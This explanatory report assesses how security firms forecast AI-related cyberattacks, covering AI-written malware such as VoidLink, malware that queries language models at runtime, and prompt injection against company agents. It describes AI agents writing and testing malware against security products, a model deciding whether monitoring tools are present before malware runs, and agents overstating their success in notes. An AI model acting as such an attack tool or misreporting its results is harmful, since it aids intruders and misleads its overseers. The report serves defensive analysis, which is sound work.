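# AI-Related Attack Vectors Forecast by Security Firms, and How They Are Assessed Today

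## How security firms forecast attacks that involve AI

A threat researcher studies attackers and their tools, usually at a security firm or a large technology company. Much of the work is investigating past attacks, such as how a company lost its data, but towards the end of each year many firms also publish a forecast for the next one. AI is prominent in recent forecasts, and it is the core of all the predictions in *The AI-fication of Cyberthreats*, Trend Micro's forecast for 2026. In *Preparing for Threats to Come*, Greenberg (2025) wrote that Google's forecast for the same year contained no "crystal ball" predictions, and that Google's analysts and responders had based it on trends they were already seeing.

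Most forecasts of AI-related attacks are extrapolations from something a researcher saw once, or from the researcher's reasoning about how someone could carry out an attack. They therefore depend a good deal on what the researcher saw and where they saw it.

### Where the knowledge comes from

Security firms get their closest view of attacks from incident response, in which a company that discovers a break-in calls in specialists to read its logs, examine its machines and work out what the intruder did. Telemetry, the data that a firm's products report from customers' machines and networks, is broader but less detailed. It includes, for example, which files ran and which ones the product blocked. Sophos, which published *AI Security 2026* (2026), does incident response and collects telemetry from more than 625,000 customer organisations. It also has a laboratory that takes malware (malicious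 software) apart and a team that reads criminal forums in several languages.

Researchers also search malware repositories. The best known is VirusTotal, a website where anyone can upload a suspicious file to have it checked by many antivirus programs, and where researchers can search other people's uploads. SentinelOne's *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild* describes how two researchers searched a year of uploads for API keys. Programs that use a commercial AI model normally contain such a key, a secret string that gives them access through someone's account, and each provider's keys have a recognisable format. The search found more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys. Harmless programs contain keys too, so the researchers also looked for written instructions to a model inside the files and used small AI classifiers to judge which instructions seemed malicious. This led them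 to previously unknown malware.

Unlike security firms, companies that run AI models can read what the attacker typed. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, scores suspicious accounts for risk. As part of the score, Claude grades the person's technical skill from their written requests and the tools they had the model use.

Researchers also build attacks themselves, often as a proof of concept, which shows that an attack can work without attacking anyone, and sometimes to give defenders practice. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) describe practice exercises from MITRE, a US non-profit, in which defenders attack a company chatbot through the text it receives.

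### AI as the tool, and AI as the way in

A language model is an AI system that produces text or code in response to written input, called a prompt. On its own it can only answer, but it becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools that let it work towards a goal in a series of steps, such as opening a file, running a program, checking the result and trying something else. A connection that lets a model read from or act on another system, such as email or a code repository, is called an integration.

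Sophos classifies threats by whose AI is involved. One category is attackers who use AI as a tool. In the simplest cases, a person has a model write a script, or a phishing email that tricks someone into giving up a password, and then uses it manually. In more advanced cases, malware queries a model while it runs. In the most advanced, the attacker sets a goal and AI agents carry out the intrusion.

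Other attacks go through the victim's AI. Companies now give agents access to email, documents and business applications, sometimes with authority to send messages or start transactions. Manky (2026), who leads threat intelligence at the security firm Fortinet, points out in *AI, trusted access, criminal services are changing the outlook for defenders* that such an agent is worth attacking even if its software has no flaw in the usual sense, because whoever hijacks it can use its permissions. One way to hijack it is prompt injection, in which the attacker puts text where the model will read it, such as in an email, and the model follows that text as if its user had written it.

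Attacks that use AI to build malware and attacks on companies' AI agents need different defences. Malware written by a model still behaves like malware, so a product that watches for that behaviour has a fair chance of catching it. An agent that forwards a file on a stranger's instruction is only doing something its owner allowed it to do. In its *2027 Threat Forecast*, ZeroFox says attacks on companies' agents and their credentials will likely grow faster than attacks that use AI to build malware, because valid access does not trigger malware detection.

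### An ordinary intrusion

It is hard to judge what AI changes without an ordinary intrusion for comparison. Suppose an accountant at a machine-tool maker installs a free program that contains an infostealer, malware that collects saved passwords and the session cookies that keep a browser logged in. The thief has no use for the company himself, so he sells the stolen data to an access broker, who checks that the password works and offers access to the company's network to other criminals. ZeroFox puts the average price of lower-tier access at under $500 by the third quarter of 2026, down from about $1,427 in early 2023. The credentials of a domain administrator, who controls the accounts on a network, averaged about $8,000.

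The buyer logs in, and no alarm goes off because the password is right. He uses the accountant's computer to list the other machines, the accounts and the shared folders. He finds an administrator's password that someone stored carelessly and uses it to move from machine to machine until he reaches the file server. He copies whatever is worth taking, perhaps contracts and payroll records, to his own server. If he has installed malware, he sends it commands and receives data from it through a channel that defenders call command and control.

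The intruder then demands money. Traditionally, the intruder also runs ransomware, which encrypts the company's files, and sells the key back. Increasingly, intruders skip encryption and only threaten to publish the data they stole. At Unit 42, the research arm of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, the share of extortion cases that involved encryption fell from 92% to 78%, according to Digitalisation World's *Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report 2026*.

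Defenders' standard names for these steps come from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attackers' methods. Packt's *Introducing the MITRE ATLAS Matrix* lists initial access, discovery (looking around), lateral movement (moving from machine to machine), collection, exfiltration (copying the data out) and impact, among others.

AI can help at any of these steps. A model can write the lure, interpret a list of machines, sort stolen files by value, or help with the blackmail. In one DragonForce ransomware case, Sophos strongly suspects that the attackers used AI to write a detailed report on the stolen data, including the legal risks, which they showed the victim during negotiations. In its summary for 2026, Sophos says attackers still need the same access and movement as before, but get through these steps faster.

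Attacks also mostly succeed for ordinary reasons. Palo Alto Networks' *Incident Response Report* (2026) found that misconfigurations or gaps in security coverage materially helped the intruder in more than 90% of incidents. In mid-2026, Andy Piazza, director of threat intelligence at Unit 42, saw early signs of attackers adopting AI but still did not think AI-assisted attacks had reached a level that should make organisations redesign their defences.

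### Five levels of evidence

Headlines rarely make clear whether an attack is only an idea or already happens every day. Five levels cover this range: speculated, demonstrated, sample found, used in an attack, and common.

An idea is speculated when someone has only described it. For example, IT-Online's *Security threats to look out for in 2027* (2026) reports a prediction by the security firm TrendAI that by the end of 2027 criminal markets will price compromised systems by the AI access they offer, the way they already price cryptocurrency wallets. That may well happen.

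An attack is classed as demonstrated when someone has built it and it worked. For example, a team at New York University built ransomware in which a language model runs the attack from reconnaissance to a personalised extortion note, with no human involved.

The next level is a working sample whose author's purpose is unknown. SentinelOne searched VirusTotal and found MalTerminal, a Windows program that uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to write ransomware code when it runs. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had deployed it, and noted that it could be a proof of concept or a tool for authorised security testing.

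AI counts as "used in an attack" only if there is a victim. In May 2026 Sophos found a rogue device on a customer's network where about a dozen AI agents were writing malware and testing it against security products, including Sophos's own. Sophos later confirmed that the same operator had gone on to deploy ransomware and steal data. The agents claimed in their notes that they had near-universal success against the products, but the evidence did not fully support this. Sophos found no AI inside the malware the operator deployed; the agents had cut weeks of development to days.

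An attack type counts as common only when there are many cases of it from many places. AI-written deception comes closest to meeting that standard. Sophos describes AI-assisted social engineering (tricking people rather than machines) as past the experimental stage and in regular use, and it has found criminals advertising voice bots for fraudulent calls.

MITRE uses a similar scale in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines a technique as feasible if it has worked in a research setting, demonstrated if it has worked in an authorised test or on a realistic system, and realized if a threat actor has used it in a real incident. The scale separates research results from real attacks well, but it has no category for a file of unknown purpose, and a technique that one gang tried once gets the same label as one in wide use.

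### Why a sample does not prove an attack

In August 2025 the security firm ESET (2025) announced the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock, after finding Windows and Linux versions on VirusTotal. ESET said it had not seen PromptLock in any actual attack and thought it was a proof of concept or unfinished work. On 3 September it added that academic researchers had contacted it, and that their prototype closely resembled the samples. The researchers were from New York University, and one of them told CyberScoop that the team had uploaded its prototype to VirusTotal during final testing, and that ESET had found it without knowing its origin.

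Uploading a file to VirusTotal is an ordinary way to find out whether antivirus products recognise it, and students, testers and criminals all do it. The trouble starts when people report a discovery as a "first". Recorded Future's *AI Malware* counts four "first-ever" reports between July and November 2025, including PromptLock's, and finds that vendors are quick to make stronger claims than anyone can independently verify.

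For *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), Unit 42 collected 405 malware samples with some connection to AI and checked how many had ever been found on customers' machines. Twelve had, and seven of those were versions of a single ransomware family, FunkSec, which several researchers believe a language model partly wrote.

Many of the other 97% were research code that attacked only the author's own machine or a private network, and that printed debugging messages a working criminal would have switched off. Others were the same file, uploaded repeatedly by one organisation during office hours, as happens when a security team tests its own defences. The rest had AI in their names but did not contain or use it.

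The 3% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, however. Unit 42 published in August 2026, but its data from customers' machines covers only December 2024 to June 2025, so it could not include malware written later. The collection also leaves out malware that a model helped to write if nobody recognised the model's role. The data still supports the narrower point that the number of samples collected does not measure the number of attacks.

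*Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, counts a software flaw as exploited "in the wild", meaning by real attackers, only if there is reliable evidence that someone ran malicious code on a system without its owner's permission. Scanning, research and proofs of concept do not count, but failed attempts do, even against a decoy machine, because the attacker intended to exploit the flaw.

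### What "very likely" commits a firm to

A forecast that something "may" happen can't be proven wrong. Some firms therefore use a fixed set of probability terms borrowed from the intelligence services. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, gives analysts seven expressions of likelihood, each with a probability range.

| Expression | Probability |
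| --- | --- |
| almost no chance | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | 5–20% |
| unlikely | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| likely | 55–80% |
| very likely | 80–95% |
| almost certain(ly) | 95–99% |

The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a US non-profit, adopts the same words for its threat reports in *Words of Estimative Probability, Analytic Confidences, and Structured Analytic Techniques*. ZeroFox also uses them, and an appendix to its *Military Strikes on Iran* (2026) states that each expression refers to a set range.

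ZeroFox forecasts that AI agents will "very likely" become a routine part of intrusions in 2027. On ODNI's scale, "very likely" means a probability of 80 to 95 percent, so one wrong forecast would be weak evidence that the firm is overconfident. Out of twenty such forecasts, one to four should fail. If eight fail, the firm was overconfident, and if none ever does, it should have used a stronger term.

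"Roughly even chance" means that the analysts looked and could not tell which outcome was more likely. In the Iran report, ZeroFox said there was a roughly even chance that supposed Iranian government data, which an untested forum user was giving away, was authentic. The key points of the 2027 forecast use only "likely" and stronger words, which makes sense because few readers want a list of predictions with even odds.

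A forecast needs a definite event as well as a probability. ZeroFox thinks it very likely that police will take over or infiltrate another big criminal forum or market before the end of 2027, which anyone can check in a year's time. "A routine part of intrusion campaigns" is much harder to check, because the forecast gives no frequency for "routine". Trend Micro's predictions for 2026 mostly omit probabilities. One is that agentic AI "will" handle critical parts of ransomware attacks with no human oversight. Taken literally, that is a certainty, but the probability Trend Micro had in mind is unclear.

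Analysts rate their confidence in a judgment by the evidence behind it, separately from how likely the event is. They can think something likely but have low confidence in that view because it rests on one source. ODNI forbids analysts to put confidence and likelihood in the same sentence. Sophos' *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language* reserves "high confidence" for sound arguments with consistent, high-quality reporting from several sources and few gaps. Researchers use the word "confidence" mostly when they name a culprit.

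### What each firm can see

Sophos and Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 each see attacks only on their own company's customers, so their data omit companies that buy from a rival or buy nothing. Even inside a customer's network, the use of AI is mostly invisible because a script looks much the same whether a person or an AI wrote it. Sophos could describe one attacker's dozen agents only because the attacker had left the full set of tools on a device that its analysts could examine. Sophos concludes that the true number of AI-assisted attacks is probably higher than any vendor can show. This inference is reasonable, but it also serves the commercial interests of firms that sell protection against such attacks.

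A model developer, by contrast, can see prompts, but only those sent to its own model, and it often can't see what happened to the victim. Even prompts to its own model can be out of reach if the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download it. The PromptLock samples ran an open-weight OpenAI model on a local machine, and OpenAI would have had no prompts to read if a criminal had done the same.

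Evidence from forums also has limits. An advertisement for an AI tool is evidence only that someone hopes to sell one, and good customer reviews are not much better. Counts of advertisements can mislead too. ZeroFox saw about 370 offers of network access in the first quarter of 2026, down from 620 a year earlier, but doubts that this means less crime. Police had taken down several of the forums where brokers advertised, and ZeroFox thinks the sales have moved to private channels, where it sees less of them.

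## Malware written with AI: VoidLink and the samples around it

Soon after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, security researchers began to predict that language models would write malware, such as ransomware, for people who could not program. They also predicted that the volume of malware would grow. Antivirus products recognise much known malware by its signature, such as a piece of text inside the file or its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one byte of the file changes. If a model can rewrite a program on request, an attacker can use a new version on every victim, and defenders face many variants that match no known signature.

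For three years there was little evidence of advanced malware written by AI. The clear cases came mostly from beginners or largely copied open-source tools, according to *VoidLink* (2026), a report by the security firm Check Point's research arm. Check Point considers the malware described in the report, also called VoidLink, the first advanced malware that AI wrote almost entirely.

### What VoidLink does

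In December 2025 Check Point found a small group of unfamiliar Linux programs, many still containing debugging information that developers normally remove before release. The programs were parts of one framework for building malware and controlling it on victims' machines. *Unveiling VoidLink* (Check Point Research, 2026) describes the framework as made mainly for cloud servers.

An infection starts with a tiny program that fetches a second one. The second program fetches the implant, the part that stays on the machine. The implant can tell which of five large cloud providers hosts the machine, and whether it is running inside a container, a sealed-off environment for a single application. It collects passwords, cloud credentials and programmers' keys to their code repositories, so Check Point suspected that software engineers might be the intended victims. The operator works from a web dashboard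 in Chinese and can add any of 37 plugins. One tries to break out of the container into the server beneath it, and another tries to log in to machines that the victim has connected to before.

VoidLink also looks for security products and calculates a risk score from what it finds. If the score is high, for example, it scans the network more slowly. A rootkit, code that interferes with the operating system, hides the implant from an administrator who lists the running programs or open connections. Linux rootkits are awkward to write because many work only on the exact version of the kernel, the core of the system, for which they were compiled. *VoidLink threat analysis* (2026), by the cloud security firm Sysdig, reports that the implant avoids this problem by sending the victim's kernel version to the operator's server, which compiles a matching rootkit and sends it back. Sysdig knew of no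 earlier malware that did this.

Check Point's first report, on 13 January, credited all this to several developers with a high level of expertise.

### How researchers concluded that AI wrote it

Three days later, Sysdig estimated a 70–80% probability that AI had helped, based only on the programs and the code inside them. The debugging messages had the same format in every module, and everything carried the version number 3. A template for decoy responses contained the name "John Doe", a placeholder typical of the examples that models learn from.

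On 20 January Check Point published much better evidence. The developer had left a folder on a server open to the internet. It held source code, planning documents and files that TRAE, a programming environment with a built-in AI assistant, creates automatically. Those files preserved parts of the developer's instructions. The developer had probably given the assistant a description of the architecture and a small existing codebase, and asked for a plan. The plan divided the work among three teams, which did not exist, and into sprints, short stages that each end in working code. It came with a set of coding rules. The assistant then wrote the code sprint by sprint, while the developer directed the work and tested the code.

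VoidLink's source code follows the rulebook so closely that its writer must have had a copy. Check Point also gave the documents to a model in TRAE, which began to produce code similar in structure and content to the original. This test shows only that a model could have written VoidLink, but the dates make it hard to believe that a person did. The earliest plan is dated 27 November 2025, and a test report from 4 December lists more than 88,000 lines of code, or over 12,000 a day.

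Researchers at the security firm Elastic obtained a separate leak containing several generations of the rootkit's source code. Elastic Security Labs' *Illuminating VoidLink* describes a file that begins with five numbered phases of fixes, including security, then stealth, then compatibility, much as someone would ask a model for one kind of improvement after another. One comment explains that a short decryption loop performs decryption, which an experienced kernel programmer would not bother to point out. The leak also included ten successive attempts to hide connections from a single network tool.

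Sysdig counted the precise Chinese comments in the rootkit as one sign of human expertise. Elastic, which had far more of the code, found the same kind of comments typical of a model. A model that gets its instructions in Chinese will comment in good technical Chinese, so the comments are doubtful evidence of human expertise.

Check Point Research says in its *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) that AI's part in VoidLink was invisible until the leak. This is a slight overstatement, because Sysdig had already estimated that an expert had left the routine parts to AI. The leak showed that AI had done much more than that.

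### How long it took, and the skill it needed

Check Point says VoidLink went from concept to working malware in under a week, when the work would normally have taken three teams 30 weeks. But the 30-week estimate comes from a plan written by an AI model, and nobody knows how long three real teams would have needed.

VoidLink's starting point is also uncertain. Cisco's threat research group, Talos, found victims going back to September 2025, two months before the leaked plan. Talos thinks those victims had version 1.0 and that the leaked documents belong to version 2.0. If so, the well-known week of work went into rebuilding malware that already worked, perhaps by someone who had learned a good deal from the first attempt. Talos still thinks a small team would have struggled to build VoidLink in about two months without AI.

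Researchers disagree about the developer's skill. Check Point and Sysdig both describe a capable person with real security knowledge. Elastic thinks someone who understands how a rootkit works, but can't program one, could now build one by testing a model's code and reporting the errors back to it. Nothing in either leak suggests that the developer was a beginner or had read all the code. One plugin, meant to exploit a known Linux flaw, could not have worked because the developer had compiled it for a Mac.

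VoidLink therefore supports a narrower forecast than the original one. Its developer did not need to type 88,000 lines, but did need to know what to ask for, how to divide the work and how to judge the result. Most people Check Point watches on criminal forums do none of this. They ask a model for malware as if typing into a search engine, and their results remain fairly crude. Capable developers post less, so the forums give little evidence of how many of them work like VoidLink's author.

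It is also unclear who has used VoidLink. As of January, Check Point had seen no infections. In February, Talos attributed several, mostly at technology companies, to a group it calls UAT-9921. The group got in with stolen passwords or through flaws in Java software, and did not seem to use AI during the intrusions. But VoidLink logs every action and has a read-only role for supervisors, features that suit an operation under legal oversight. Talos could not rule out red-team exercises, in which a company hires people to attack its own systems. Elastic took two server addresses in the operator's scripts as signs of use against real targets, but one of them is VoidLink's own command-and-control server, so they are weak evidence.

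### AI-written scripts in real intrusions

The case in Huntress' *Analyzing AI-Augmented Network Enumeration* is much more ordinary. On 3 June 2026 an intruder used stolen credentials to log in to a Windows server at one of the security firm's customers. Within minutes the intruder ran a script that mapped Active Directory, the Windows service that stores records of a company's users, computers and permissions. The script saved the results as spreadsheets and compressed them into one file. About half an hour later the intruder brought in a legitimate program that moves files to cloud storage and that thieves often use to copy data out.

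Huntress calls the script "undeniably AI-generated". Its title was "100% Working AD Information Gathering Script - FULLY FIXED", which suggests that the intruder had repeatedly pasted error messages back to a model. It tried five ways of finding the network's main server, where a person would choose one or two, and the last used an example server name that the intruder had forgotten to replace. It also produced a colourful web page summarising the theft, which Huntress thinks the model added unasked. None of these signs is conclusive alone, because an intruder could have copied such a script from a forum, but together they are strong evidence that AI wrote it.

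No product could have had a signature for the script because nobody had seen it before. The script is a small-scale example of the flood of variants. But after copying out a first batch of data, the intruder also ran SharpShares, a known tool for finding shared folders, which a product can recognise by its signature.

Other attackers use AI to make malware look harmless. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, two malware families that suspected Russian groups used against Ukrainian organisations. Both contain large amounts of decoy code that does nothing for the attack. LONGSTREAM, which downloads other malware, checks 32 times whether the computer is on daylight saving time. These checks make the file look like a routine administrator's script to a person or program skimming it.

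Malware authors padded their code long before language models existed, but a model can write pages of coherent padding in seconds. Its comments can also reveal which code is padding. CANFAIL's comments mark certain blocks as unused, probably because the attacker asked for inert code and the model labelled it.

### Traces of AI, and what compiling removes

The easiest traces to find are in the source code, the text that a programmer or model writes. A compiler translates that text into instructions for the processor and drops the comments. A researcher can use a decompiler to turn the instructions back into something like source code, but this doesn't recover the comments. PowerShell scripts like the one from the June intrusion run directly from their text, so Huntress could read the title and the forgotten placeholder.

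Compiling a program preserves the text it needs while running, especially its log messages. In Help Net Security's *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope*, Lindsay Kaye, who leads threat intelligence at the security firm HUMAN Security, lists uniform, well-spelled log messages, sometimes with emojis, among the signs she looks for in compiled code. Downing's *VoidLink*, an analysis for the security firm Ontinue, found such messages in VoidLink's compiled implant. They announced numbered phases of the start-up, but two different functions were "Phase 5" and there was no Phase 7. A person who wrote the sequence in one go would probably notice these errors, but a model that wrote the parts in response to separate requests might not, because nothing forced it to keep the numbering consistent.

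Kaye warns that not every program with these features came from a model. Tidy comments are good practice in ordinary software, and malware authors were copying example code from the internet, placeholder names included, long before they had chatbots. Authors who know these signs can also delete the comments and switch off the logging, so the known cases of AI-written malware over-represent careless authors. Check Point recommends that analysts assume AI involvement by default. Kaye doubts that knowing whether AI was involved matters much for defence, because a company protects itself by knowing what the program does on its machines.

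### Unit 42's study of 405 samples

Unit 42 concluded in August 2026, from a study of 405 samples, that defenders can mostly carry on as before if malware does the same things whether a person or an AI wrote it. Only 12 of the samples had turned up on customers' machines.

Unit 42 collected the files from VirusTotal, published research and WildFire, Palo Alto Networks' service for running suspicious files in isolation. It included files that had AI as a working part, such as malware that queries a model while it runs, files that AI helped deliver, and files that only used an AI brand, such as cryptocurrency miners with "ChatGPT" in the filename. The researchers then searched for the 405 hashes in records from customers' computers and, separately, in the files that customers' firewalls and computers had sent to WildFire. The second search found between 15 and 20.

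Much of the rest was research code, including ransomware that demanded payment to the first Bitcoin address ever created, from which nobody can recover the money.

The 12 files belong to five families. Unit 42's text counts seven versions of the FunkSec ransomware, but its list of files has eight, which brings the total to 12. The most widespread file was a fake recipe application called Recipe Lister, which reached more than 50 organisations. The other three were a fake Dropbox installer that opened a back door, a password stealer and a malicious component disguised as part of a Chinese antivirus product.

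Unit 42 reports that Palo Alto Networks' products blocked every sample that tried to reach a customer, using existing methods. Recipe Lister carried a valid-looking digital signature, which at first kept the product from flagging it. But few computers in the affected organisations ran anything from that signer, and the file's contents were almost perfectly random, a sign of packed or encrypted code. WildFire then confirmed that the file was malicious.

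Unit 42 concludes that AI changes how people write malware but not how it runs. According to an earlier Unit 42 article, this is because attack techniques depend on the technology of the target machine. Ransomware, for example, has to open and overwrite files whether a person or an AI wrote it.

### How far the conclusion holds

That argument is sound, and evidence from outside Palo Alto Networks supports it. Sysdig found that VoidLink's way of running programs from memory triggers a default rule in Falco, a free monitoring tool. Sysdig, Huntress and Palo Alto Networks all sell detection, so they have a commercial reason to say that behavioural products work. But the Falco rule is public, and anyone with a copy of VoidLink can test it.

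The 12 files are weaker support. Several are on the list because of how criminals delivered or branded them. For example, Unit 42 included the fake antivirus component because it arrived alongside AI-themed lures. FunkSec is the only family with several examples of AI-written code from the field, and all its versions date from the first six days of January 2025. Unit 42 takes that pace as a sign of AI help, though a programmer can easily recompile a program seven or eight times in six days after small changes. So the field evidence on AI-written malware comes largely from one early family, which Check Point attributes to inexperienced attackers. Unit 42's customer records also end months before VoidLink's developer started using TRAE.

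The search method is a bigger problem, because Unit 42 looked for exact copies of files that researchers already had and had linked to AI. A script that a model writes for one intrusion, like the one Huntress found, has its own hash and would never match. The forecast was that AI would produce a flood of such one-off variants, which a search for 405 known hashes can't detect. The 3% figure is therefore almost useless for estimating how much malware on customers' machines was written by AI.

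Malware that products can detect may still do damage. Huntress could reconstruct the June script because Windows had logged it, and the script's behaviour was noisy and familiar, but Huntress says the intruder still copied data off the server. Unit 42's finding also comes only from machines that ran its own products. It is much less reassuring for a company that has no such product, or has one that nobody monitors overnight.

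AI can also help malware evade detection without changing what it does. The ransomware operator whose agents Sophos discovered in 2026 had them rewrite malware and test it against products from Sophos, CrowdStrike and Microsoft. Attackers have always tested their work against antivirus software, but each attempt used to take a programmer's time. Agents let an attacker test many more versions before the first attack, and only one has to get through.

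## Malware that consults a language model while it runs: BlackMamba to VOLTA

In March 2023 the US security firm HYAS published BlackMamba, a demonstration keylogger (a program that records what a person types). BlackMamba contained no keylogging code of its own, so each time it started, it requested new code from an OpenAI model. It ran that code in memory without saving it as a file and sent the captured text to its author through Microsoft Teams. HYAS tested BlackMamba against a leading security product, which it did not name, and reported that the product raised no alert.

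An attacker who uses a model to rewrite malware before an attack still sends out a finished file, and researchers who obtain that file can write a signature for it. BlackMamba suggested that there might soon be no finished file, and a signature would have nothing to match if the harmful part existed only in memory and differed on every machine.

That fear was only partly justified. The program that requests the keylogger is a file that does not change. It holds the prompt, the API key and the address of the AI service, so an antivirus company that gets one copy can recognise the others. Products that monitor behaviour can still catch the keylogger itself. HYAS's result covers one unnamed product, so it gives little idea of how others would have done.

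### What the attacker gains and pays

Most later malware of this kind works in much the same way. The author writes a prompt in advance and puts it in the program with an API key. On the victim's machine, the program may add facts to the prompt, such as a list of files. It then sends the prompt to a company that runs a model. The reply contains either code for the program to run or a decision about which of its built-in actions to carry out.

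One gain for attackers is that the file reveals less. Malware often checks for security tools before it does anything harmful, and an analyst can normally read the list of tools in the file. Unit 42 describes a dropper, a program that installs other malware, with no such list, so an analyst who has only the file can't tell which tools would stop it. The dropper sends GPT-4 a description of the machine and goes ahead only if the model's response is that the machine is safe. In one log entry, the model's response was not to run because Sysmon, a Microsoft monitoring tool, was present.

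The malware's traffic also goes to a well-known AI company rather than a server the attacker owns. Defenders routinely block attackers' servers, but a firm whose staff use chatbots all day can't easily block OpenAI or Google. And a model can keep selecting the next step while the operator is asleep.

This design has drawbacks for the attacker. An unrecognised program that suddenly contacts an AI company stands out on a monitored network. The provider can use the key inside the file to find and close the account, which cuts off every copy that uses the key. Anyone who finds the prompt can read in ordinary language what the author wanted. According to SC Media's *First ‘autonomous AI C2 implant’ uses panel of models to vote*, refusals, rate limits and malformed replies can also slow or stop such an attack.

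Unreliable output may be the most awkward drawback. Criminals normally test their code before they use it, but code that a model writes during the attack runs for the first time on the victim's machine, with nobody there to repair a script that fails. If the model produces a working script 95% of the time and the attack needs five working scripts in a row, the attack succeeds about 77% of the time (0.95 to the fifth power).

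### The samples and how far each one got

| Malware | Model | What the model does | Evidence level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BlackMamba | an OpenAI model | writes a keylogger | demonstrated |
| PromptLock | gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI, open-weight) | writes ransomware scripts | demonstrated |
| PROMPTSTEAL, or LameHug | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (Alibaba, open-weight) | writes commands that collect documents | used in an attack |
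| PROMPTFLUX | Gemini 1.5 Flash | rewrites the malware | sample found |
| HONESTCUE | Gemini | writes a downloader | sample found |
| PROMPTSPY | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | reads a phone's screen and chooses where to tap | sample found |
| CLOSEDQUORUM | DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini | votes on the next action | sample found |
| VOLTA-AUTODOXER | Claude Opus 4.6, with two substitutes | appraises stolen data | sample found |

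PromptLock, the ransomware that ESET found on VirusTotal and that turned out to be a New York University prototype, leaves more of the work to the model than anything else in the table. The program is largely prompts and the code that runs the model's replies. The model writes short Lua scripts, which run on both Windows and Linux, to look through the files, copy out the valuable ones and encrypt them.

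In the university's paper, *Ransomware 3.0*, Raz and colleagues (2025) tested the design on a simulated personal computer, a company server and an industrial controller. The models identified between 63% and 96% of the sensitive files, depending on the machine. One complete attack used about 23,000 tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, and would cost roughly $0.70 from a commercial provider.

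PromptLock's open-weight model cost nothing per request, and no company could refuse its requests or close its account. But few victims have a computer that can run such a model comfortably. A criminal would probably have to run it on their own server and connect to it from the victim's network, and defenders already know how to block that kind of server. Unit 42 still sees attackers struggling to put models on victims' machines, and knew of no malware in the wild that used a model running there to choose its actions.

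PROMPTSTEAL is the only program in the table with public evidence of use in an attack. Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, reported it in July 2025 under the name LameHug, after phishing emails delivered it to government bodies. Google Threat Intelligence Group attributes it to APT28, a hacking group that works for the Russian government. The program poses as an image generator. While the victim types image descriptions, it requests two sets of Windows commands from an open model hosted on the platform Hugging Face. One set collects information about the computer and its network. The other copies Office, PDF and text files from the usual folders into a single folder. PROMPTSTEAL runs the commands it receives without checking them and sends the results to the attackers.

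A beginner could have written those commands. Leaving them out of the file gives the attackers some protection from signature detection, but the file still contains the prompts, which describe the same job in plain English. The attackers seem to have used a language model as a trial rather than because they needed one. Still, Google found newer samples with better-hidden code and a different way of reporting back, so APT28 evidently thought the trial worth continuing. Google thinks the group stole its Hugging Face keys. SentinelOne counted more than 280 keys in the malware, which would let it keep working if Hugging Face cancelled a few.

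### Three programs that depend on Gemini

PROMPTFLUX comes closest to what people feared in 2023 because its launcher is also supposed to change. Google Threat Intelligence Group found it in June 2025. It is a dropper written in VBScript, an old Windows scripting language. One version contains a prompt for Gemini to rewrite the entire program every hour, and the malware saves the result where Windows will run it at the next start. It also tries to copy itself to USB drives and shared folders. Each new version must contain the Gemini API key, the decoy program and the instructions for the next rewrite, or the rewriting stops.

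PROMPTFLUX's developer had switched off the function that replaces the malware's old code with new code, and had limited the number of requests to Gemini. Google concluded that PROMPTFLUX could not break into a device or network in that state, and disabled the developer's accounts. Recorded Future, which grades AI malware by maturity, puts PROMPTFLUX at its first level, "Experimenting", and PROMPTSTEAL at its third.

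HONESTCUE, which Google Threat Intelligence Group saw in September 2025 and described in February 2026, is less ambitious. It uses Gemini to write only the second stage of an infection, a short piece of C# code that downloads and starts another program. HONESTCUE compiles this code in memory with a standard Windows component, so no file is left on the disk. Google points out that the prompt is not malicious in itself. Many programmers have legitimate uses for code that downloads and runs a file, so a model given only the request has little basis for refusing it.

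A single VirusTotal account submitted many slightly different HONESTCUE samples, perhaps to see which ones antivirus products would miss. Google takes this as a sign that the malware comes from one person or a small group with modest skills, probably still at the proof-of-concept stage.

PROMPTSPY, an Android backdoor that ESET discovered in early 2026, uses Gemini to work out where to tap or swipe on a phone's screen. Ordinary code does this badly because the positions of buttons vary with the manufacturer and the version of Android. PROMPTSPY uses Android's accessibility functions, meant for people who can't use the screen normally, to turn what is on the screen into text. It sends this text to Gemini with a goal. Gemini returns an action, such as a tap or a swipe, with its coordinates, and the malware performs it.

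Early reports described PROMPTSPY using Gemini only to pin itself in the list of recent apps, which makes it harder to close. Google Threat Intelligence Group later found that a separate routine, not the fixed prompt, supplies the goal, so the same mechanism could probably serve other purposes. Without AI, the malware can also record and replay the victim's PIN or unlock pattern, and cover the "Uninstall" button with an invisible overlay so that pressing it does nothing. Its operators can send it a new Gemini key through their own server, which weakens the provider's best defence, disabling the key. Google named no victims and said that no app on its Play store contained PROMPTSPY.

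### Models that vote, and a model that appraises

Cisco's Talos group published two further samples in autumn 2026. *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026) describes CLOSEDQUORUM, a Windows program that steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. An operator normally sends such a program its orders, but CLOSEDQUORUM instead queries up to four companies' models in turn. Each model picks an action from a fixed menu, and the program chooses the action with the most votes. DeepSeek's vote breaks ties.

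A fixed menu deals with much of the unreliable output because the malware ignores malformed replies, and having four providers reduces the damage from a refusal or a closed account. But Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026) lists only three choices: stealing data, injecting code and setting the malware up to survive a restart. An ordinary program could do all three in a sensible order without a language model. Fetterman argues that the design matters because a whole phase of the attack no longer needs a person, whereas AI had previously mostly made the person faster. He did not see the malware run from start to finish, because the public copy had placeholders instead of API keys. He connected the developer to posts on criminal forums about payment-card fraud.

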